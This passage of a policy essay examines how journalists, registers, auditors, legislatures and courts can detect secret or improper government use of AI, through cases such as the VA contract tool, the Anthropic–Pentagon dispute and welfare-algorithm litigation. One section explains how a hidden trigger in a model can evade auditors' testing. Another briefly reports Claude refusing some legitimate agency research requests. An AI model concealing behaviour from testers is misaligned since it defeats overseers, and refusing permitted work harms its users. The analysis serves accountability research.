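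In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts after reading only about the first 2,500 words of each. It had valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged a contract for internet service because Lavingia had told the model to cancel anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", according to a companion ProPublica article. Half a dozen experts reviewed the code, and all of them called it flawed.

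The leak showed that the tool existed, what its author had asked it to do, and how badly it performed, but not who made the final decisions. Lavingia and the VA both said that people reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and Lavingia said VA staff corrected the tool's errors. Some employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who decided. The reporters confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. The department said at the time that it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all, so even if all of those had been flagged, at least 70% of the flagged contracts had not been cancelled. A flag therefore didn't guarantee cancellation, though it may have determined the outcome for some contracts if reviewers merely approved the tool's suggestions.

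The tool was also less secret than a leak on a memory card suggests. Lavingia had posted a version of the code online in late March, with Musk's approval, he says. VA contractors found it and wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. ProPublica's story appeared 80 days after he wrote the tool, which is encouragingly fast compared with earlier scandals. But a team that wanted secrecy would not hire someone like Lavingia, who believed in openness and talked to the press.

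ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King cited the coverage when they asked the department's inspector general to investigate. According to their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), the committee's minority staff had been looking into the cancellations since February and had analysed more than 650 of them.

The inspector general's review came out in September 2026. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that 435 contract actions, worth about $1.1 billion over their full terms, had ended permanently. In May 2025 the VA had told Congress that the figure was $120.9 billion. The senators had asked about the use of algorithms, but the findings that Military Times describes cover numbers and procedures, not Lavingia's tool. In one episode, officials had less than 11 hours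 to review 1,049 contract actions, but this happened in February 2025, before Lavingia arrived, so his tool did not cause the rush.

### How many questions it takes

If a system answers the public, outsiders can test it without an insider or the operator's cooperation. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup tested New York City's official chatbot for businesses. It told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Reporters can find mistakes this common with a few dozen questions.

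Rare behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose a hidden instruction changes a system's answer in one case in 10,000. The chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must fall to 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 queries. Through a fast connection to the model, a tester could send that many in a day. Through a public website that allows 20 a day, it would take more than four years. Even if all 30,000 answers look normal, the behaviour could still occur in nearly one case in 10,000, and a government handling 10 million files a year could be mistreating close to 1,000 people.

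The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the behaviour when they see it. A single strange answer looks like an ordinary mistake unless they can compare it with the answer to a nearly identical query, and sending two versions of every query doubles the work.

Someone who wants to hide the behaviour can make the search much longer. If the trigger appears 100 times less often in the testers' queries than in real use, the testers need about 3 million queries. If the trigger is a password, or a date after the test, no number of random queries will be enough. Volkswagen used a similar method in its diesel cars, with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and in 2015, after further testing by regulators, the company admitted using the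 software. Testers are most likely to find hidden behaviour when their queries look exactly like real cases.

Reporters and outside researchers also do much better with a specific suspicion. The Rotterdam reporters could query the model as often as they liked, but even if each of the 315 inputs had been a yes or no, there would have been about 7 × 10⁹⁴ combinations to try. They found the effects of language and gender quickly because they looked for them. If reporters could query the ministry's model, one who suspected the road scheme could take 50 applications, change only the district in each, and get a clear answer from 100 queries. But the public can't query that model. The ministry runs it on applications once a year, and a reporter can't apply on behalf of a fake town.

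### Permission to look

Testing can be illegal or at least legally risky. American researchers, including Christian Sandvig, wanted to test whether job websites discriminated, but this required fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and sued the government. In Sandvig v. Barr, a federal court ruled in March 2020 that breaking a public website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. The following year, in Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the law's ban on unauthorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. The Court did not decide whether a written policy, without a technical barrier, can make access unauthorised.

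Prosecution is therefore less of a worry than it was, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that the company was trying to punish its critics, but the organisation still had to pay lawyers for months. Also in 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith.

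The European Union has gone further and given researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers use their publicly accessible data to study risks to society. Since October 2025, researchers at recognised institutions have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that isn't public. That month the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after opening the case. X challenged the fine in court in early 2026.

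A two-year wait is discouraging for anyone studying an election, though the fine is large enough to give other platforms a reason to comply. The larger gap is that Article 40 applies to TikTok but not to a transport ministry, so a European academic may have a stronger legal claim to data about which videos a platform promotes than to data about which towns a government pays.

### Fewer reporters with better tools

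Most newsrooms also could not afford two years of requests in a dozen countries, and the road scheme would be a local story in 4,000 places. Northwestern University's journalism school counted 213 American counties with no local news source in 2025, and the country has lost well over a third of its newspapers since 2005. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion meant for public broadcasting. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, its local government's borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. They argue that lenders worry more about waste when nobody is monitoring the government. This is plausible, although newspapers may also tend to close in places already in decline.

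AI reduces the labor that some of this work requires. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a small non-profit newsroom, trained a machine-learning program to search thousands of police misconduct files. The program found 54 complaints about the handling of missing-person cases that the official categories had obscured. The resulting series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. The same year, the *New York Times* used AI to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of leaked recordings from a network of election activists. In both cases, reporters checked the software's results.

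A reporter could use the same kind of technology that replaced the ministry's assessors to repeat their work alone, but only if she obtained all 4,000 road applications. Her own model could score them against the published criteria over a weekend, and she could then check a sample by hand.

### Whether people believe the evidence

Even a well-documented story may fail if its subject can persuade people that the evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend, because real evidence becomes easier to deny as people learn about convincing fakes.

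Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and published the results in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response in which he called the story misinformation, apologised or said nothing. When participants had read about the scandal, calling it misinformation won him more support than apologising or staying silent, including among supporters of the other party. It mostly failed when they had seen a video. The false denials didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

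The video result is reassuring but may not last, because the researchers ran these experiments before anyone could cheaply generate realistic video, and viewers today have better reasons to doubt what they see. Newer evidence suggests that mentioning AI can make people doubt true information. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false, so readers became warier without rejecting everything.

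Proof of a secret instruction to a language model is likely to be text. Denials worked against that kind of evidence, and anyone can type a fake prompt in a minute. ProPublica's story was hard to dismiss because Lavingia confirmed that he had written the code. The minister and her advisers would have no reason to confirm their instruction. If a leaked copy appeared in a newspaper, they could call it a forgery, and the supplier's log might be the only way to prove otherwise. A reporter can ask for that log but can't force the supplier to hand it over.

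## Registers, auditors and legislatures, and the exception for national security

An auditor or a legislative committee can often demand the supplier's log without waiting for a town to complain, but they need to know there is something to examine. Several governments have tried to help by publishing lists of the algorithms they use.

### What the registers contain

Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The record covers the tool's purpose, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people oversee it. This requirement is government policy rather than statute. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that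 the register had only 33 records as of January. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% were already using AI, so the register was almost certainly missing many tools.

The Netherlands opened its register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. Registration was voluntary, and some of the missing systems were experiments or minor office tools. Even so, the auditors learned far more by asking than a citizen could from the public register.

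An executive order that Donald Trump signed in December 2020 required American agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Congress later wrote the requirement into law, and the lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed were incomplete or inaccurate. Because the inventories are annual, they also might well not have listed Lavingia's contract-cutting program at Veterans Affairs until after ProPublica had exposed it.

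The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies to register their use of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, in a database run by the European Commission. Anyone will be able to read most of it, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the authorities can see. The Act doesn't cover military or national security systems. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the public will learn little from the database before then.

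In each of these schemes, the agency writes its own entry. The minister in the road scheme could truthfully register "a language model that ranks applications against the published criteria" and leave out her private instruction. The entry would still be useful to an auditor, who could check it against the log. If she registered nothing, the omission might be a breach, but somebody would have to notice it.

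### Twenty-three Australian agencies

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information, looked for omissions of this kind in October 2025. It found 64 statutes that let officials use a computer program to make decisions, and 23 agencies with authority under them. Australian law already requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they follow in decisions about the public. The OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could discover, with fairly simple searches of an agency's website, that the agency automated decisions. Its staff searched for phrases such as "automated decision" and read each agency's plans and AI statement.

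All 23 agencies reviewed by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) had published something under the disclosure scheme, but only four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions, and they were unclear about how they did so. According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, another nine (39%) mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten (43%) did not mention it. None of the 23 had published guidelines or a policy on automated decisions, though one referred to a policy that the OAIC couldn't find on the agency's website.

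The 17% may understate the disclosure rate, because some agencies with the authority to automate decisions may not be doing so, and the OAIC did not ask them whether they were. Its staff looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews. The text of the report counts two agencies that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, but the detailed results show three. If the detailed results are right, seven agencies probably automated decisions and four of them disclosed it. The true disclosure rate therefore lies between 17%, if all 23 agencies automate decisions, and 57%, if only those seven do.

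Agencies can also be open about AI while leaving out simpler software. One regulator said on its website that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. This may well have been true, but the regulator was using an ordinary program to calculate fees, which the OAIC learned from the explanatory notes to legislation. A register limited to AI would have left out Robodebt, which ran on simple arithmetic. The OAIC wants agencies to disclose every type of automation, down to simple calculators, along with the law that allows it, a list of the decisions involved, and their policies.

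The regulator was partly responsible for agencies' failure to disclose automated decisions, because its guidelines had never told them to. It is now revising the guidelines, and the Attorney-General's Department has commented on a draft. The Robodebt scandal seems to have had some effect, since Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran the scheme, was one of the four agencies that did disclose, with a web page devoted to automation.

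From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law, including government agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect individuals, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The duty applies to programs that use personal information, so a ranking of towns would probably fall outside it.

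### What auditors and committees can compel

Auditors have much stronger powers than visitors to a website. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to departments' documents, although it is not allowed to question the merits of government policy. American inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine but also report to Congress. They can read almost any agency record and subpoena documents from private companies, so an inspector general could get the road scheme's log from the supplier. Both the Audit Office and the inspectors general publish findings and make recommendations, but neither can order a minister to stop what she is doing.

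In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government was using. Only three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had problems including weak security and a failure to check for bias. Nobody had to prove a personal loss to trigger the audit, which makes it a good example of police-patrol oversight.

An audit of the road scheme would probably find errors without immediately revealing their cause. Marginal towns received 200 of the 500 awards, but would have received 100 if they had won at the same rate as the rest. The private instruction therefore produced about 200 wrong outcomes among the 4,000 applications, with 100 towns winning that should have lost and 100 losing that should have won. An auditor who rescored 60 random applications by hand would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong outcome, and would find three on average. Three mistakes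 in 60 look like ordinary sloppiness, so to find the cause she would have to notice that they all favoured marginal districts or ask for the instructions given to the model. She might do neither if she was only checking whether the money had been spent on roads.

Legislative committees can question ministers in public, but the legislature's majority usually controls the committees. In the US Congress, a committee's majority decides whether to issue a subpoena. If an official defies it, Congress mostly depends on the Justice Department to prosecute or on a slow lawsuit. The senators who wanted an investigation into the use of algorithms at Veterans Affairs were in the minority, so they wrote to the inspector general. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January 2027.

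Germany gives the opposition more power, because a quarter of the members of its parliament, the Bundestag, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. In 2014 the Bundestag began an inquiry into surveillance by the NSA. The committee learned that German intelligence had been running search terms supplied by the Americans through its own interception systems, and asked for the list. The government refused, saying that disclosure would damage cooperation with the United States, and appointed a retired judge to read the list instead. Germany's constitutional court upheld the refusal in 2016. The committee's members heard a summary of the list but never saw the search terms themselves.

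### Dismissing the inspectors

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued, and the government argued that the Constitution lets a president remove executive officials and that Congress can't make him wait. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

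Earlier presidents had also removed inspectors. Ronald Reagan dismissed all those he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some of them. Barack Obama removed one in 2009, and legislators from both parties complained that his reasons were inadequate. A president can reasonably argue for choosing his own inspectors, because voters can't hold an inspector to account if nobody can remove him. But the notice period was meant to let Congress find out whether an inspector was about to lose his job for investigating something, and Judge Reyes's ruling left the notice requirement with little force.

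The inspector general offices survived. After Trump dismissed the inspector general at Veterans Affairs, the office, under a successor he nominated, produced the September 2026 review that contradicted the department's figures for cancelled contracts. This suggests that career auditors can continue to produce embarrassing findings, but it is weaker evidence of which investigations a new inspector general decides not to open.

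The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on Americans' rights, lost more of its capacity. It has five seats and access to classified files. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum, so the board could not formally begin new investigations. The government argued that the statute did not protect members from removal. A federal judge disagreed in May 2025, but that July an appeals court let the removals stand while it considered the case.

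The board had often been weak before this. After Congress made it independent in 2007, its seats stayed empty for years under both George W. Bush and Obama. It became fully operational only in May 2013, a month before Snowden's first leak. Its valuable report on the bulk collection of telephone records came in January 2014, after the leak had exposed the programme. The report concluded that the law did not authorise the collection, and that the programme had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation the board had examined.

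### Two black boxes, one inside the other

Almost every arrangement described so far makes an exception for national security. The EU's AI Act excludes it, the American inventories omit national security systems, and the heads of several American security departments can block an inspector general's audit if they tell Congress why. Some exception is sensible, because a public register of targeting software would help an enemy evade that software, but national security is also where a small group could most easily hide its use of AI to make decisions.

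In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a government lawyer on national security, uses the title phrase to describe the result. The outer box is secrecy about the programme, and the inner box is the opacity of the AI system. In a largely favourable review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) values the book most for showing in detail how the double black box hampers the people meant to act as checks.

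The first of these people are the government's own lawyers, who may need to know what data a system learned from to decide whether an operation is lawful. Deeks expects them to struggle to trace that data, especially when a contractor trained the system. A lawyer who approves an operation based on a supplier's summary provides little more scrutiny than an official who approves whatever the model recommends.

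Legislators may not even learn that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, or that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so, as Deeks points out, they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not want to know, since both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China. Either of the first two conditions can therefore fail.

Inspectors general can get past the secrecy around a national security programme because they can obtain security clearances and demand files. They can then question officials about the decisions those officials made. But when a model made the decisions, its operators may not know why, so inspectors general also need specialists with clearances who can test the model.

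Secrecy and technical opacity do more harm together than separately. Outsiders can test a public system that nobody fully understands, as reporters did in Rotterdam. A secret programme run by people has witnesses who can explain it. When a secret programme is run by an opaque system, most of the few people allowed to examine it lack the skills to do so, and researchers who have those skills are kept out.

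Deeks acknowledges that exposure is possible, and describes two cases in which public opposition made an agency change its plans for AI. Patel adds that Congress has required the government to declassify important opinions of the secret surveillance court, and that the public has learned from them how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. The government had long kept those programmes hidden, so it can probably release more about national security AI than it admits.

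### Notifying Congress about a system that never stops

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute that would set limits on high-risk national security AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. The executive would have to report on such systems much as it reports covert actions, for which the president signs a written finding and informs the intelligence committees. It would also have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, under a rule similar to the 1973 War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. A new joint committee of the House and Senate would specialise in AI.

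Patel thinks reporting would be better than the present situation but doubts that these models fit. A covert operation or a troop deployment is a discrete event that someone can describe in a letter. An AI system that supports commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to specify which outputs or incidents would require notice. Patel also asks whether legislators would need the training data, an inventory or a simulation to understand what they were told, and whether their staff have the expertise to use any of it.

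A system that screens two million messages a day and flags one in 10,000 produces 73,000 flags a year. If the agency reported each flag, nobody would read the reports. If it sent only one notice, when the system started, Congress would not hear about later changes to what the system looked for. A more practical rule might require notice of a new purpose, a new model, a new category of people, or an error rate above a fixed limit. That rule would catch an openly recorded change of purpose, but not one that three people made privately and did not record.

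A joint committee would at least let a few legislators build up expertise. But like the senators who knew about the telephone records, they might fully understand a system and still lack a lawful way to publish what they know, which is the third condition.

Some of Patel's own suggestions would be easier to adopt. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to inventory national security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety each year, but not to publish any of the results. Patel proposes that agencies release unclassified summaries, and that their internal privacy offices get guaranteed staff and direct access to congressional committees. Both proposals still depend on agencies describing their systems honestly, though more people would have to cooperate to falsify an inventory than to avoid making one.

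Deeks observes that, at present, only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own use of national security AI. As an example of how loose these rules can be, Patel cites a 2023 Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Deeks also considers whether technology companies could restrain the governments that buy from them. Patel doubts they could, because the companies are pressing for more military use of AI and may be careless or untruthful about their systems. A dispute between the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since tested the idea.

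American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

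The two bans existed only in a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once it had been deployed. A monitor in the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The Pentagon at first justified the designation partly by suggesting that Anthropic might have a "backdoor", but later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's lack of access reassured the court on this point, but it also meant that if officials had used Claude for a purpose the contract banned, the company would have had to learn of it from somebody else.

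A supplier therefore has the most influence before it signs, but even then its influence is limited, because refusing denies the government only that supplier's product and doesn't prevent the use. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. His memorandum of 9 January had already called for an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

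Defenders of the government object that suppliers shouldn't have such influence at all. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about how to conduct war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or restrict essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The democratic argument has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives, but it is stronger against a company that interferes during an operation than against one that declines in advance to sell something. The Pentagon says Anthropic wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its two bans. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation.

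Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It also found that the designation broke a statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary", though it accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring no hostile motive, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

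The majority in Washington also saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It concluded that the Pentagon had designated the company because it refused a contract term, and treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

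The Washington ruling could also affect models that refuse improper requests, which are one proposed replacement for reluctant clerks. The evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at a government agency. The California court had identified the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and had found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court nevertheless accepted that the way a company trains its model could constrain military operations and so create a supply chain risk. A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful surveillance now has to consider whether it could lose government business as a result.

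Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties made a similar point in a brief supporting a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. It is hard to know whether other suppliers will drop their restrictions, because they could do so without announcing it.

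The dispute drew public attention to the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI, and millions of people learned that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But this happened because Anthropic was willing to risk its government business and could afford to sue. Even then, the Pentagon did not show the company its internal documents justifying the designation until after the lawsuit began.

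## What courts can demand and where they stop

A court can order a government to hand over papers that it has refused to give reporters, researchers and opposition politicians, and can then annul the government's decision, so the fourth condition often depends on judges. In this process, called judicial review, judges examine whether a public decision was lawful, but not normally whether it was wise. They can't open a case themselves, so someone has to bring one and get it through several stages, each of which is harder when the decision came from a hidden AI system.

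### Someone who can sue

A claimant usually has to show that the decision harmed her, a requirement American lawyers call standing. A town that applied to the road scheme could probably do this. In a 1993 case about city building contracts, the US Supreme Court treated losing a fair chance to compete as an injury, even for a bidder who might have lost anyway. All 3,500 unsuccessful towns might therefore have standing, but none would sue without suspecting that something was wrong. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that people can live under biased automated decisions and never realise it.

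Deadlines make this worse. In England a claimant normally has three months to file from when the grounds for her claim arose, whether or not she knew about them. A judge can extend the time. None of the older secrets or the welfare scandals came to light that quickly.

SyRI was a Dutch system that linked government records on work, taxes, benefits and housing to find people who might be committing fraud. According to the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020), the authorities used SyRI or its precursors in 22 joint anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014, nearly all aimed at particular neighbourhoods. The authorities did not separately notify the people SyRI flagged, who could find out only by asking. Civil-rights groups, a council representing benefit claimants and two writers brought a case, joined by a trade union. They challenged the law that authorised SyRI, so they didn't need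 to find a resident whom the system had wrongly flagged.

That approach works only if there is a law to challenge. SyRI was based on an act of parliament, with detailed rules in a decree, but the road minister's instruction exists only in a prompt.

### A reason why the decision was unlawful

A claimant must also say what was unlawful, for example that the officials lacked the legal power, followed an unfair procedure, acted irrationally, violated a right or used their power for an improper purpose. The road scheme is a clear case of improper purpose, and British judges have ruled on a very similar one. In 1987 the leaders of Westminster City Council in London, under Shirley Porter, adopted a policy of selling council homes in eight marginal wards because they expected the buyers to vote Conservative. In December 2001 the House of Lords held in Porter v Magill that the policy was unlawful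 and restored an order for Porter and her deputy to repay about £26.5 million.

The law in that case was fairly simple, but proving the purpose took an auditor with access to the council's papers and the power to question the people involved, and it still took 14 years. If three people using a language model had done the same thing, the auditor would have had fewer papers to read and almost nobody to interview.

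A claimant who can't prove the purpose can still challenge the method, as two South African organisations did over the Social Relief of Distress grant. The government introduced the grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income, and it now pays R370 (about $23) a month. To test whether an applicant was poor enough, software checked her name against government databases and obtained from her bank the total paid into her account that month. If the total exceeded R624, the software disqualified her, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a neighbour without an account. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two claimants, says 79 grant applicants supported the case with sworn statements.

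In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) found both checks unreasonable, unfair and unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The claimants cited a 2021 study suggesting that old employment data led the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. The agency that runs the grant had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

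Twala went further and concluded that officials wanted to exclude eligible people and save money, because they kept using checks they knew to be inaccurate. The Treasury had argued that it wanted to prevent fraud and that no other method could measure income as reliably on such a scale. Twala's inference is open to dispute, since incompetence or a lack of alternatives might also explain why officials kept a bad tool. But it helps claimants against automated systems, because they can establish purpose without a confession or incriminating memo if they prove that officials knew about the errors and carried on.

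Twala also gave too little attention to some of the figures in the judgment. When the government tightened the rules in April 2022 and made applications online-only, approvals fell within a month from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at 69%. Most of the drop came from people who didn't apply under the new rules, so they had no rejection to challenge.

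The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated checks aren't unlawful in themselves. The claimants won because these checks made common mistakes that ordinary people could describe. A ranking that is right about 3,800 towns and wrong about 200 would be much harder to call irrational.

### The file that the judge reads

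A court reviewing a decision normally looks only at the administrative record, a file the agency compiles of the material it says it relied on. In the United States, a claimant who wants more usually needs strong evidence that officials acted in bad faith or left something out. An official who thinks of a language model as a tool, like a calculator, might honestly leave the prompt out of the file. A minister who wanted to hide the model's role would leave it out too, and the judge would see the same file in both cases.

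South African law offers a review procedure in which the government must produce the record and its reasons. The grant claimants used an ordinary application instead, and the government objected that this denied it the chance to explain itself. Twala rejected the objection because the ministers and the agency had filed several rounds of sworn statements, in which they could have given any explanation they wanted.

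Gaps in a record can also count against the government. allAfrica's *Victory for Future Generations* (2026) describes a case over new coal-fired power stations, in which another High Court judge found the record "ominously silent" on children's health and ruled against the minister. The ruling stands because the Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed the minister's appeal in October 2026, without deciding the main arguments. The government had already dropped the coal plan by then. The gap counted against the minister because officials should have considered children's health. The record in the road scheme would have no such gap, because it would omit only the factor that officials weren't allowed to consider.

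Even a complete record can mislead. American examiners must use a program called eCAT when they first decide a Social Security disability claim. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that eCAT takes examiners through a five-step legal test with fixed screens and required fields, then generates the official explanation that judges later read. If the software has no place for a line of reasoning that the law allows, that reasoning never reaches the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option to consider it. The Social Security Administration once reconfigured eCAT to stop examiners from inadvertently deciding claims under one particular rule, without amending the rule.

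This example is weaker than Talbert's general argument. Talbert doesn't identify anyone who lost a claim because of the change, and the change may only have prevented a common mistake. Claimants who keep appealing can also get a hearing before an administrative judge who takes new evidence. A second example in the essay is more worrying. US immigration officers use a program that recommends whether to detain someone, and their agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

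The road minister could exploit the same weakness by having the model export only its scores for traffic and road condition, adjusted to fit the ranking she wanted. The judge would receive a file that covered only the published criteria.

### An explanation for the person affected

Many legal systems require officials to give reasons, at least for decisions about individuals. In West Virginia, a company's secret algorithm cut the Medicaid funding of a woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer live in her family home. As Katyal recounts, a federal court sided with her because nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or why it had produced that figure.

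European law is more specific about what counts as an explanation. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit-scoring firm how it had reached the result, and the firm cited trade secrets. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

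The court also ruled that a firm claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or a judge, who then decides how much of it the customer can see. This sensibly lets someone independent check the explanation without publishing the formula. In an earlier case about the German firm SCHUFA, the same court had ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a person sign off doesn't necessarily remove the right to an explanation.

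An honest explanation would expose the road scheme, because it would show that moving a town to a marginal district would have changed the result. But the right belongs only to people, and only for decisions about them based on their personal data, so it doesn't cover towns. Enforcement is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in the phone customer's favour in 2019, but more than five years later the customer still had no adequate explanation.

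### When a company owns the formula

American courts reached almost opposite conclusions in two cases about secret software. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned Loomis's high scores on COMPAS, the tool whose error rates ProPublica later examined, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the tool's maker kept the formula secret. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores, and that the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

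The court did require that judges receive written warnings about the tool, including that its formula is secret, and it barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. One justice, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS well enough. Lawyers on both sides couldn't answer basic questions about it, and the court had turned down the company's offer to file a brief.

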